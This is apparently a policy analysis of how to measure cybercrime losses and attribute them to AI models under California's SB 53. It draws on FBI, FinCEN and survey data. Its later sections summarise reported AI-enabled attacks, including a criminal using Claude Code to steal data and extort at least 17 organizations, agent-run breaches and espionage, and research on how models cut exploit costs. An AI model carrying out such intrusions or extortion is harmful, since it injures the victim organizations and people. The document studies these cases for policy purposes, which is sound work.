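The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public through a website. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, and reported losses rose 26 percent from the year before, to $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Victims outside the United States accounted for almost $1.6 billion of that. At the 2025 rate, reported losses reach $1 billion every 17 or 18 days.

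The average loss was $20,699, so about 48,000 complaints of that size add up to $1 billion. But the average varies greatly between types of crime, as the table shows for the five costliest types and three others.

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported loss | Average loss | Loss in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | $632 million |
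| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | $30 million |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | $19 million |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 | $19 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | $19 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 | $10 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 | $3 million |
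| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 | $0 |

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account to redirect a payment, such as the deposit on a house. Most of the investment losses come from cryptocurrency scams, in which the victim sends money to a fake trading platform that shows fake profits.

Fraud accounts for about 85 percent of the losses. Crimes the FBI groups as "cyber threats" (botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware and the hijacking of phone numbers) account for about $518 million, or 2.5 percent. Most reported dispersed losses therefore come from deceiving people, with or without a computer break-in. A model that ran such a fraud on its own could still meet the conduct requirement in SB 53, because obtaining money by deception is a form of theft under California law.

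### Complaints that mention AI

The 2025 report has a separate category for AI, with 22,364 complaints (2.2 percent of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3 percent). The average loss per AI complaint, about $39,900, is nearly twice the average for all complaints.

A complaint enters this category if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. A complaint about a fake fund that advertised an "AI trading robot" could count even if people wrote every message, while one about a chatbot that passed for a human would be left out unless the victim suspected AI and mentioned it. The $893 million could therefore be too high or too low, though undercounting seems likely to grow as synthetic voices and text get harder to recognize.

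The FBI argues that the figure for AI-related losses is too low because many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. Its evidence is that investment complaints with a reported AI connection came to $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion. The FBI may well be right, but the gap between the two figures doesn't establish this, because the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI.

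The category's figures are also slightly inconsistent. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so the AI complaints listed by type should add up to the category's totals, but they come to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses. For complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, one table lists losses of $659 million and another lists $742 million. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about which scams used AI, but they matter when the total is this close to $1 billion.

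### Records of ransomware payments

IC3's ransomware loss figure is far too low to measure the damage. It normally leaves out lost business, wages, files, equipment and the cost of outside help. It also omits attacks that companies report directly to an FBI field office, and some victims who report to IC3 don't state a loss. None of the 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI has a recorded loss.

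Payment records give a better idea of how much victims pay in ransom. In FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime office analyzed the reports that banks and other financial firms must file about suspicious payments. Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025) puts the peak at $1.1 billion in 2023, from 1,512 incidents. Payments fell to about $734 million in 2024, from 1,476 incidents, according to SecHub's *FinCEN data shows $4.5B in ransomware payments, record spike in 2023*.

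SecHub reports a median payment of $155,257 for 2024, but dividing the total by the number of incidents gives an average of about $497,000. An average that far above the median suggests a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large losses make up much of the total.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency on public ledgers, found about $820 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2025, 8 percent less than in 2024, even though gangs claimed about 50 percent more attacks (The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). Only 28 percent of ransoms were paid, according to *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*, but Bashir (2026) reports that the median payment rose by 368 percent.

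The 8 percent fall may disappear as Chainalysis revises its figures. It first put the 2024 total at about $814 million and later raised it to $892 million, because it keeps finding addresses that belong to attackers. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $899 million, slightly more than the revised 2024 total.

IC3's $32 million is about 4 percent of the Chainalysis total. Chainalysis counts payments from every country, which explains part of the gap, but missing reports and missing amounts probably explain most of it. Even the Chainalysis total, which covers a year of attacks by every known gang, is below $1 billion. Ransoms alone would therefore rarely take one gang's attacks past California's threshold, and any estimate above the threshold would depend heavily on repair costs and lost income.

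### How much crime goes unreported

Victims may not report a loss because they are ashamed, the sum is small, or they expect nothing to come of a complaint. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) cites a total about seven times IC3's, which would mean that victims report around 14 percent of losses. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, compares $15.9 billion in reported scams with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. On those figures, victims report about 3 percent of losses.

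Dividing reported losses by the share of victims who report gives an estimate of the true total, but the estimate is too high if people who lose more are more likely to report. Suppose 100 people lose $50,000 each and 900 people lose $500 each, for a true total of $5.45 million. If half of the first group and 5 percent of the second report their losses, the police receive 95 reports worth about $2.52 million. Dividing that amount by the 9.5 percent of victims who reported gives $26.6 million, almost five times the true loss.

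A victim survey avoids this problem because it also covers people who never complained. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (2023), estimated that 23.9 million people aged 16 or over had experienced identity theft in the previous year, with losses of $16.4 billion. In 2025, IC3 received 31,675 identity theft complaints, roughly one for every 750 victims in the survey's estimate, with losses of $186 million.

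The comparison exaggerates how much goes unreported, because the years differ and the survey includes misuse of an existing credit card, which most people sort out with their bank. IC3 may also classify a complaint that involves identity theft under another crime type. But even after a large correction, most victims would be missing from the FBI's figures.

### How one survey answer can add billions

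Surveys have a serious weakness of their own when they estimate money. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley found that one or two answers often supply most of a survey's estimate. Slides by Florêncio and Herley (2016) give the usual formula, which in words is:

Estimated loss = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of the losses they report

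If a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses among 250 million adults, each respondent represents 250,000 adults. A respondent who lost $500 adds $125 million to the national estimate. If the same person types $50,000 by mistake, the estimate rises by almost $12.4 billion. Mistakes like this don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to offset them. The same mistake in a complaint to IC3 would add only $49,500 to its total, since IC3 adds up complaints without scaling them.

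Honest answers can produce almost equally misleading estimates when a few people suffer most of the losses. Suppose one adult in 10,000 loses $50,000, so that the true national loss is $1.25 billion. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of including none of these victims, which would give an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least $12.5 billion, ten times the true loss. A survey of this size therefore could not show whether the loss was above or below $1 billion.

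Survey refusals add another error. If 1 percent of people are victims and victims are twice as likely as others to respond, about 2 percent of respondents will be victims. The estimate will be roughly double the true figure even if every respondent answers accurately.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that people should have "no faith in any of these estimates". In Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), a colleague shared their low opinion of such surveys but tried to defend "perhaps, a small exception". Florêncio and Herley's verdict seems too harsh for surveys that only count victims, because each person counts at most once, however large the loss. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' count of 23.9 million victims is therefore more trustworthy than its loss estimate of $16.4 billion, though its large sample makes the loss estimate much more reliable than one based on 1,000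 people.

### Double counting and recovered money

Loss totals omit unreported losses, but they can also count the same loss twice. In the FinCEN data, financial firms filed 7,395 reports about 4,194 incidents, or roughly 1.8 per incident. If a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange both report the same $155,000 ransom, adding their reports together gives $310,000.

Losses can also be counted twice across agencies. AARP cites a figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams in 2025 from the Federal Trade Commission, which also collects complaints. Adding the FBI's $8.6 billion would give $16.5 billion, but a victim can complain to both agencies, so the true total of reported losses is lower.

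The FBI says IC3 removes duplicates "as much as possible", but some overlap remains in recovery scams, where a criminal offers to retrieve money the victim has already lost. IC3 received 10,516 such complaints with $1.4 billion in losses, which may include money lost in the earlier scam. If someone loses $80,000 to a fake trading platform and then pays $5,000 to a fake law firm, they might report $80,000 the first time and $85,000 the second. The two complaints would add up to $165,000, although the person lost $85,000.

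A reported loss can also be too high if some of the money is later recovered. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.164 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 percent. Victims may not get the frozen money back, but even if they got all of it, it would equal only about 3 percent of the total losses reported to IC3.

Recovery matters much more in individual cases. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent a fraudster more than $6 million. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of a fraud in Missouri a month earlier, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. The recorded loss could be more than $6 million or almost nothing, depending on whether it was recorded before or after the recall.

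Together, these errors probably leave IC3's total too low. Correcting for duplicates and recoveries might remove about a tenth of reported losses, whereas the estimates of unreported crime imply a total several times larger.

### What to include in the cost

Two accurate estimates can still differ widely because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and seven colleagues separated four amounts:

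- criminal revenue, the money that criminals receive;
- direct losses, the money and other harm that victims suffer;
- indirect losses, which fall on society more widely, such as sales lost because people no longer trust online shopping;
- defence costs, such as security software, staff training and police work.

The cost to society is the sum of the last three. This sum excludes criminal revenue because victims' direct losses already include most of it.

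Suppose one gang attacks 10,000 small firms in a year, and 2,800 of them each pay a $100,000 ransom. Every attacked firm spends $30,000 on repairs and loses $30,000 in income. Nervous customers withhold $150 million in spending, and 200,000 other firms spend $5,000 each on better backups.

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | $280 million |
| Ransoms and repairs only | $580 million |
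| All direct losses | $880 million |
| Direct and indirect losses | $1.03 billion |
| Direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs | $2.03 billion |

The gang's attacks cost more than $1 billion only if the estimate includes losses that its victims did not bear. SB 53 would probably count the ransoms and repairs, possibly the lost income, and almost certainly not the backups. If each attack is a separate incident, the largest loss that counts is $130,000 without lost income, or $160,000 with it.

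Real differences can be much larger. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. But defence spending protects against many criminals at once, so there is no clear way to assign a share of it to one gang or one AI model.

The ransomware figures from FinCEN and Chainalysis measure criminal revenue, while IC3's total measures part of the direct losses. A headline figure in the hundreds of billions may include more categories of loss as well as more victims, so comparing it with a legal threshold makes sense only after checking what it includes.

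### The delayed federal reporting rule

Mandatory reporting could reduce some of this uncertainty. In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a reporting rule for organizations in 16 sectors, such as energy, healthcare and finance. They would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

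The rule is not in force. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. By then it planned to publish the final rule in May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that CISA was still gathering comments at public meetings in June 2026.

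CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, as of November 10, the review was still pending and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The text of the final rule is not public. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says companies may still want to contest several points, including which organizations and incidents the rule will cover.

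Once in force, the rule should give a much better count of attacks on important organizations. Its ransom reports would also reveal payments that victims now keep quiet. But the government would still learn little about the total cost of most attacks, because few victims know it within 72 hours. UnitedHealth took most of a year to reach a final figure for the attack on Change Healthcare.

The rule would also miss most dispersed losses. It applies to organizations, but much of the fraud reported to IC3 takes savings from individuals. More than 1,400 of IC3's 3,611 ransomware complaints came from businesses outside the critical sectors, such as law firms, electricians and engineering companies. Such businesses could presumably still choose not to report attacks.

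The reports might be more useful for linking incidents. On November 9, 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed voluntary form that asks about attackers' methods using terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. Mascellino reports that CISA expects better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. If 40 hospitals described the same unusual method in one week, analysts would have good reason to suspect a single campaign, but they would need other evidence to confirm it because criminals copy each other's methods.

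### Which losses belong together

The data on dispersed losses can support a claim about the yearly total. IC3's figure would have to be more than 20 times too high for reported losses to fall below $1 billion, and none of the known errors is nearly that large. Reported losses from investment fraud, business email compromise, tech support fraud and personal data breaches each exceeded $1 billion.

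Applying a legal test that counts losses from one incident, or even from one scheme, requires knowing who caused each loss. Complaints to IC3 sometimes help investigators find out. They helped the FBI attribute more than $48.7 million in losses to a call-center network in Noida, India, which had deceived more than 600 Americans. In San Diego, complaints led investigators to more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims of another alleged network, with losses above $40 million. These are dispersed losses with a common perpetrator, but it would take about 20 networks the size of the one in Noida to reach $1 billion.

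Larger schemes may exist. Americans reported $7.2 billion in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, most of which the FBI blames on organized criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia. If a single enterprise took 14 percent of that, its victims lost more than $1 billion. The FBI's report does not divide the losses by enterprise, so it does not show whether any did.

For ransomware, IC3 does record which malware the attackers used, and the ten most common kinds accounted for 56.8 percent of reported incidents. But gangs often rent their malware to other criminals, so unrelated groups may have attacked two victims of the same malware.

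The AI category doesn't record which model a criminal used or how closely anyone supervised it. Losses in the category total $893 million, so no model could have passed $1 billion on those complaints alone. But the losses involving a model might also include scams whose victims never suspected AI. Identifying those scams would require the criminals' account records or the developer's logs, which victims don't have.

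## Evidence from AI-enabled attacks and the problem of attributing losses to a model

AI developers, security firms and journalists have reported hundreds of attacks in which criminals or spies used AI. Some had dozens or hundreds of victims, but the reports mostly count organizations, records and passwords rather than financial losses. To compare an attack with a damage threshold, someone has to estimate the losses and then decide how much to attribute to the model.

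### How AI-enabled campaigns spread over victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortion campaign in which a cybercriminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from what may have been 17 or more organizations in about a month, then threatened to publish it. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands were mostly between $75,000 and $500,000, with a few higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

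If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of California's $1 billion threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 2,000 payments of that size. If 28 percent of victims paid, as with ransomware in 2025, the criminal would need about 7,100 victims, which would take 35 years at 17 a month. Thirty-five such criminals could reach the threshold in one year, but the losses would then come from 35 unconnected campaigns.

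Anthropic has since reported larger operations. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes one in which attackers took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes another, an espionage campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations. Attacks have also become faster. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a financially motivated attacker who used a team of AI agents.

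| Campaign | Targets | Duration | Known loss | How AI use came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organizations | About a month | Demands of $75,000 to $500,000, payments unknown | Anthropic investigated activity on its own service |
| Software provider, 2026 | Roughly 200 customers | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic investigated |
| Russia-linked espionage | More than 20 organizations | Some time between December 2025 and August 2026 | Unclear, probably secrets more than money | Anthropic investigated activity on its own service |
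| Credential theft, 2026 | Thousands of credentials | Under six hours | Unclear | Unclear |

The software provider's case is probably the easiest to treat as a single incident, because all 200 customers lost data through the same company. But if the attackers only copied the data, California courts might find almost no property damage. The six-hour credential theft would satisfy any test of closeness in time, but a stolen password is not yet a loss. Criminals may use the passwords against unrelated firms over the following months, which would disperse the losses again.

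Even the number of victims can depend on what counts as harm. *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers who used Claude Code in a campaign against Ukrainian targets got into the administration panels of 429 websites but took records from four organizations. The campaign had four victims if only data theft counts as harm, and up to 429 if unauthorized access also counts.

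The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is meant to list every published attack in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. By November 17, 2026, it had 289 entries going back to January 2023, including 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. AI carried out at least part of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. In 25 of the 289 cases, AI ran the whole attack on its own, and these are the most likely to meet SB 53's condition about human oversight.

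The site counts published reports rather than crimes, so some of the growth in these numbers may reflect greater interest in the subject. It also records very little everyday crime, since most of the AI-related complaints to the FBI would interest a security firm far less than a breach of 200 companies.

### Why AI may move crime towards small targets

Cormac Herley, one of the Microsoft researchers who criticized cybercrime surveys, had earlier asked why so few internet users seemed to become victims when close to two billion people were online and many neglected basic security. In his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he answered that most people are not worth attacking individually.

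Herley distinguished between scalable and targeted attacks. A scalable attack, such as a mass email, costs almost the same whether it reaches a thousand people or a million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and has to focus on those worth much more than average. It pays only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. Herley argued in *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* that this is why many technically possible attacks make no economic sense.

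Targets who yield nothing add to an attacker's costs, as *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains. Suppose a criminal spends ten hours on each target, at $50 an hour, and one target in 20 pays. Each paying victim then costs the criminal $10,000 in effort, so anyone likely to pay less isn't worth targeting. If a model does the same work for $2 per target, the cost per paying victim falls to $40. Even if only one target in 1,000 pays, the cost is $2,000.

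Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied similar reasoning to large language models (LLMs). An exploit is a way of taking advantage of a software flaw, and their "toy economic model" of one is:

Value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Attackers have traditionally preferred software with millions of users because a program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. The table shows how a model could change this, using invented figures and assuming that an attack reaches 1 percent of users.

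| | Popular program | Obscure program, no model | Obscure program, with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Takings at $20 per victim | $2 million | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the exploit | $500,000 | $20,000 | $500 |
| Profit | $1.5 million | −$18,000 | $1,500 |

With the model, attacking 1,000 obscure programs is as profitable as attacking one popular program. The victims lose $2 million in total either way, but the attacks on obscure programs spread that loss across 1,000 different flaws at $2,000 each. A single-incident test might well add up the losses from the popular program but count each $2,000 loss separately.

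Carlini and colleagues also expect models to raise the profit per victim. Attackers have so far had to choose between making the same crude demand of many people and studying a few people closely, but a model could study everyone closely. To test this, the researchers had models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for sensitive information. The models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool and made fewer mistakes, but the search cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. The researchers said some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices to change that.

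Their argument has two weak points. They reason that if 10 percent of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the value. That holds if a failed attempt does the attacker no further harm, but a clumsy one can alert a victim or get the attacker's account banned. The formula also leaves out the cost of collecting from each victim. Someone still has to persuade each small business to pay, receive the money and launder it, and a cheaper exploit does little to reduce those costs.

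### Testing the argument on the software flaws of 2026

If the argument is right, models should find many more flaws and criminals should exploit many more of them. The first has clearly happened. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that organizations recorded more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with AI. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, they still assumed models were worse than human experts at finding flaws.

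Whether exploitation has kept pace with the number of vulnerabilities varies by source. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives VulnCheck's figures. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, covers an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security unit. Greig (2026), in *Google*, covers an analysis by Google. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, combines several catalogues.

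| Who counted | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November | 100,222 | 1,363, a steady share of about 1.4 percent |
| Talos, year to October 2026 | Up 105 percent | Additions to the US government's list up 37 percent |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Monthly total up from 5,045 to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock, eight months of 2026 | 57,883 | 674 |

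If the number of flaws doubles and attackers still exploit 1.4 percent of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. In Talos's figures the share fell by about a third, which fits better with the view that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher took that view in July, when attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the flaws found with AI. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited.

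Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organizations can now register flaws, which raises the number published even when the software and attackers' behavior stay the same.

The share is a poor test of the economic argument for other reasons too. Defenders find most published flaws, and a criminal who finds one with a model has no reason to register it. The catalogues count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that cost one clinic $5,000 counts the same as one that cost 50,000 firms $1 billion. Many scams need no software flaw, so the catalogues don't include them.

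Catalogues may also miss the obscure software that the argument is about. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries after registering a batch of flaws on November 8. The first attacks came within a day, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

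That is good evidence that attackers will quickly target specialized software, and that a few of them can attack often. It is weaker evidence about AI, since an attack on a decoy doesn't necessarily show whether a model was involved.

Attackers seem to be getting faster in general. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two figures can't describe the same set of flaws, because if 71 percent of exploitation started within a week, the median would be under a week, so the direction of the trend is more believable than either number.

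Evidence on attackers' costs is thinner. The breach of the software provider suggests that agents can replace most of the human labor in a large attack, which would make smaller companies worth hacking. But lower labor costs do not guarantee a profit. The ransomware figures for 2025 are mixed. More attacks and lower total takings would fit a move to poorer targets, but a higher median payment would not. On balance, AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, and a large shift of crime towards small targets is plausible but not yet established.

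### Four questions behind every attribution

Attributing a loss to a model means answering four separate questions:

- Who carried out the attack?
- Did they use an AI model?
- Which model was it?
- How much of the loss would have happened without it?

The attacker's identity matters mainly for deciding which losses belong together, and identifying the attacker often takes judgment. Martin reports that Anthropic described the espionage campaign as consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A developer sees accounts, not the people using them, so it may mistake one gang with 30 accounts for 30 criminals, or unrelated criminals sharing a stolen account for a single attacker.

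Investigators are more confident in some cases than in others that someone used AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of its 289 cases as "confirmed", which requires a statement from someone in a position to know, backed by evidence such as the developer's records or prompts found on a seized machine. Another 110 are "strong", meaning that a credible firm inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and the remaining 33 are only suspected. Traces such as code style may show that a model wrote some code without showing that it had any part in the attack itself.

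Identifying the model is harder, and only 119 of the 289 entries (41 percent) name one. A frontier AI law cannot assign a duty to a developer nobody has identified. The named cases are also likely to be a skewed sample, because a developer that investigates misuse and publishes the results will have its model named more often than one that publishes nothing, even if criminals use both developers' models equally.

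### A gang's takings before and after a model

The last question, about what would have happened anyway, can change the answer completely even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose a gang steals $40 million a year, then adopts a frontier model and steals $100 million the next year. Investigators know who the gang is, which model it used, and that it used the model in every theft.

| Causal rule | Loss attributed to the model | Same rule for 15 such gangs |
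|---|---|---|
| Count every loss from a theft in which the model took part | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| Count only the increase | $60 million | $900 million |
| Count only what the gang could not have taken with another available model | Zero, if an equally good one existed | Zero |

An investigator describing how criminals use the model would want the first rule. Someone deciding whether releasing the model made crime worse would want the second, or the third if criminals could easily have switched to a competitor's model. If we ignore the single-incident test, the losses caused by the 15 gangs would pass $1 billion only under the first rule.

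The $60 million may overstate the model's effect, because the gang may also have hired people that year, or the cryptocurrency it collects may have risen in price. If its takings would have grown to $55 million without the model, the increase due to the model is $45 million. If $20 million of that came from victims whom rival gangs would otherwise have robbed, the model raised total losses by only $25 million.

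Comparing the gang with similar gangs that didn't adopt a model would give a better estimate, much as the Federal Reserve economists compared NotPetya victims' customers with other firms. But criminal gangs don't publish financial accounts, and those that adopt new tools first may already have been growing fastest.

### What "materially contribute" requires

SB 53's test is whether the developer's activities with the model will "materially contribute" to more than $1 billion in damage, but the law does not specify which of these rules applies.

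The most natural reading supports the $100 million figure. The phrase describes the link between the model and the harm, and the threshold applies to the harm as a whole. Nothing in the definition requires a court to subtract what the gang would have stolen anyway. On this reading, the entire loss counts once the model's contribution is material, and none of it counts if the model helped only slightly.

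A developer would answer that a contribution is not material if the same harm would have happened without it. California courts reason similarly in negligence cases, where conduct is generally not a "substantial factor" in a harm that would have occurred anyway. This argument is strongest for the gang's original $40 million. If the gang would have stolen the same amounts from the same victims with its old methods, the model arguably made no difference to those victims' losses.

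Zero is the hardest figure to defend under the act's wording. The act excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Legislators seem to have anticipated and rejected the excuse that a competitor's model would have given the same answer. But the exclusion concerns information, and an attack that a model carries out is conduct, so a developer could still argue that its own contribution is immaterial because an equivalent model was available. If courts accepted that argument from every developer, two developers with equally capable models could each point to the other, and neither would be responsible for the losses.

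The same uncertainty affects forecasts made before release. If a developer expects criminals to cause $3 billion in damage with its model, of which $2.5 billion would have happened anyway, the forecast damage is well above or well below the threshold depending on whether the $2.5 billion counts.

### Attacks that use several models

Criminals can combine models, using one to choose targets, another to write messages and a third to analyze stolen data. If a $100 million campaign needed all three, removing any one of them would have prevented the whole loss. Each model therefore contributed to the full $100 million, but adding the three developers' figures would count the same loss three times, giving $300 million. Dividing the loss equally, at about $33 million each, avoids this but has no basis in SB 53.

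The overlap isn't a problem for a single developer's duties, because those concern its own model. But a state that added up the developers' reports to estimate the cost of AI-enabled crime would need to know which reports described the same victims.

The number of agents used in an attack indicates little about the number of models. An agent is a model working on an assigned task, so the 44 agents described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) could run on one model or several.

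### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then has no record of what users ask it and cannot ban them. After a theft, investigators may be able to identify the model only if they seize the criminal's machine or find a copy of it in the malware.

SB 53 covers open-weight developers if their models are large enough. The definition includes developing a model as well as deploying it, so a developer's contribution to later harm can still count after it publishes the parameters. But another company may have modified the model before a gang used it, and the two companies' contributions would then have to be separated. The act doesn't cover smaller open models below the computing threshold, regardless of how much crime they are used for.

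Open-weight models also affect how much loss is attributed to other models. Suppose the gang took $100 million using a commercial model and could have taken $90 million using a free one. A rule that compares the commercial model with the next best option would attribute only $10 million of the loss to the commercial model. As free models improve, that figure shrinks, even if criminals use the commercial model in more and more crimes.

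### Who holds the records that link incidents

The 17 organizations in Anthropic's extortion case had little in common, and each received its own ransom note. Anthropic could connect them because it could see one operator's activity. Adding up the losses from such a campaign also requires the victims' own figures, payment records from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and sometimes devices police have seized.

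Suppose one account on a hosted model attacks 300 small clinics, and each loses $30,000. The developer can see that the same account was responsible for the attacks but doesn't know that they caused $9 million in losses. Each clinic knows what it lost but not that the others were attacked. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the clinics take 90 days to discover the thefts, nobody may ever be able to link the losses to the account.

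Developers share some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic passed technical indicators from the 2025 case to partners, and says it has shared intelligence from later cases with authorities where appropriate. But Martin points out that Anthropic's September 2026 report gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell what share of the total a company's selected cases represent.

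The developer is often the only party able to show that 300 thefts were one campaign, but it has an incentive not to, because under a single-incident test that finding can only increase its duties. The advocacy group ARI complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Neither the Attorney General nor these other sources would ordinarily see a hosted model's logs.

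### The November 2026 outages

A series of technology failures in November 2026 shows how broadly "AI-related loss" can be defined. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on November 11. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase was slow to process transactions on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

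The failures came within a week of one another but had almost nothing else in common. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack was involved. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Counting their costs as one incident would make little sense under any test courts use, except perhaps closeness in time.

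AI contributed indirectly to at least one outage, if the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is right. AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP in October, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Clayton said some NSA systems did "not come back up" after that patching, but the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects more such outages as AI agents find more flaws and companies rush to fix them.

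SB 53 would not count the NSA's losses, however large, because the conduct it lists does not include finding a flaw for someone to repair. A looser rule that counted any loss to which AI contributed would include them. Suppose the hurried repairs caused $30 million in outages and prevented break-ins that would have cost $200 million. The looser rule would attribute a $30 million loss to AI, even though the discovery saved $170 million overall. But if no attacker would ever have found the flaws, the repairs prevented nothing and the $30 million is a real cost of the discovery.

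## Models that estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss

A developer that assesses a model before release has no losses to add up, so it has to estimate how many attacks will happen in a year and how much each will cost. Insurers call these frequency and severity. The expected number of attacks multiplied by their average cost gives the expected annual loss. If criminals are expected to break into 500 firms a year, at an average cost of $2 million per firm, the expected annual loss is $1 billion.

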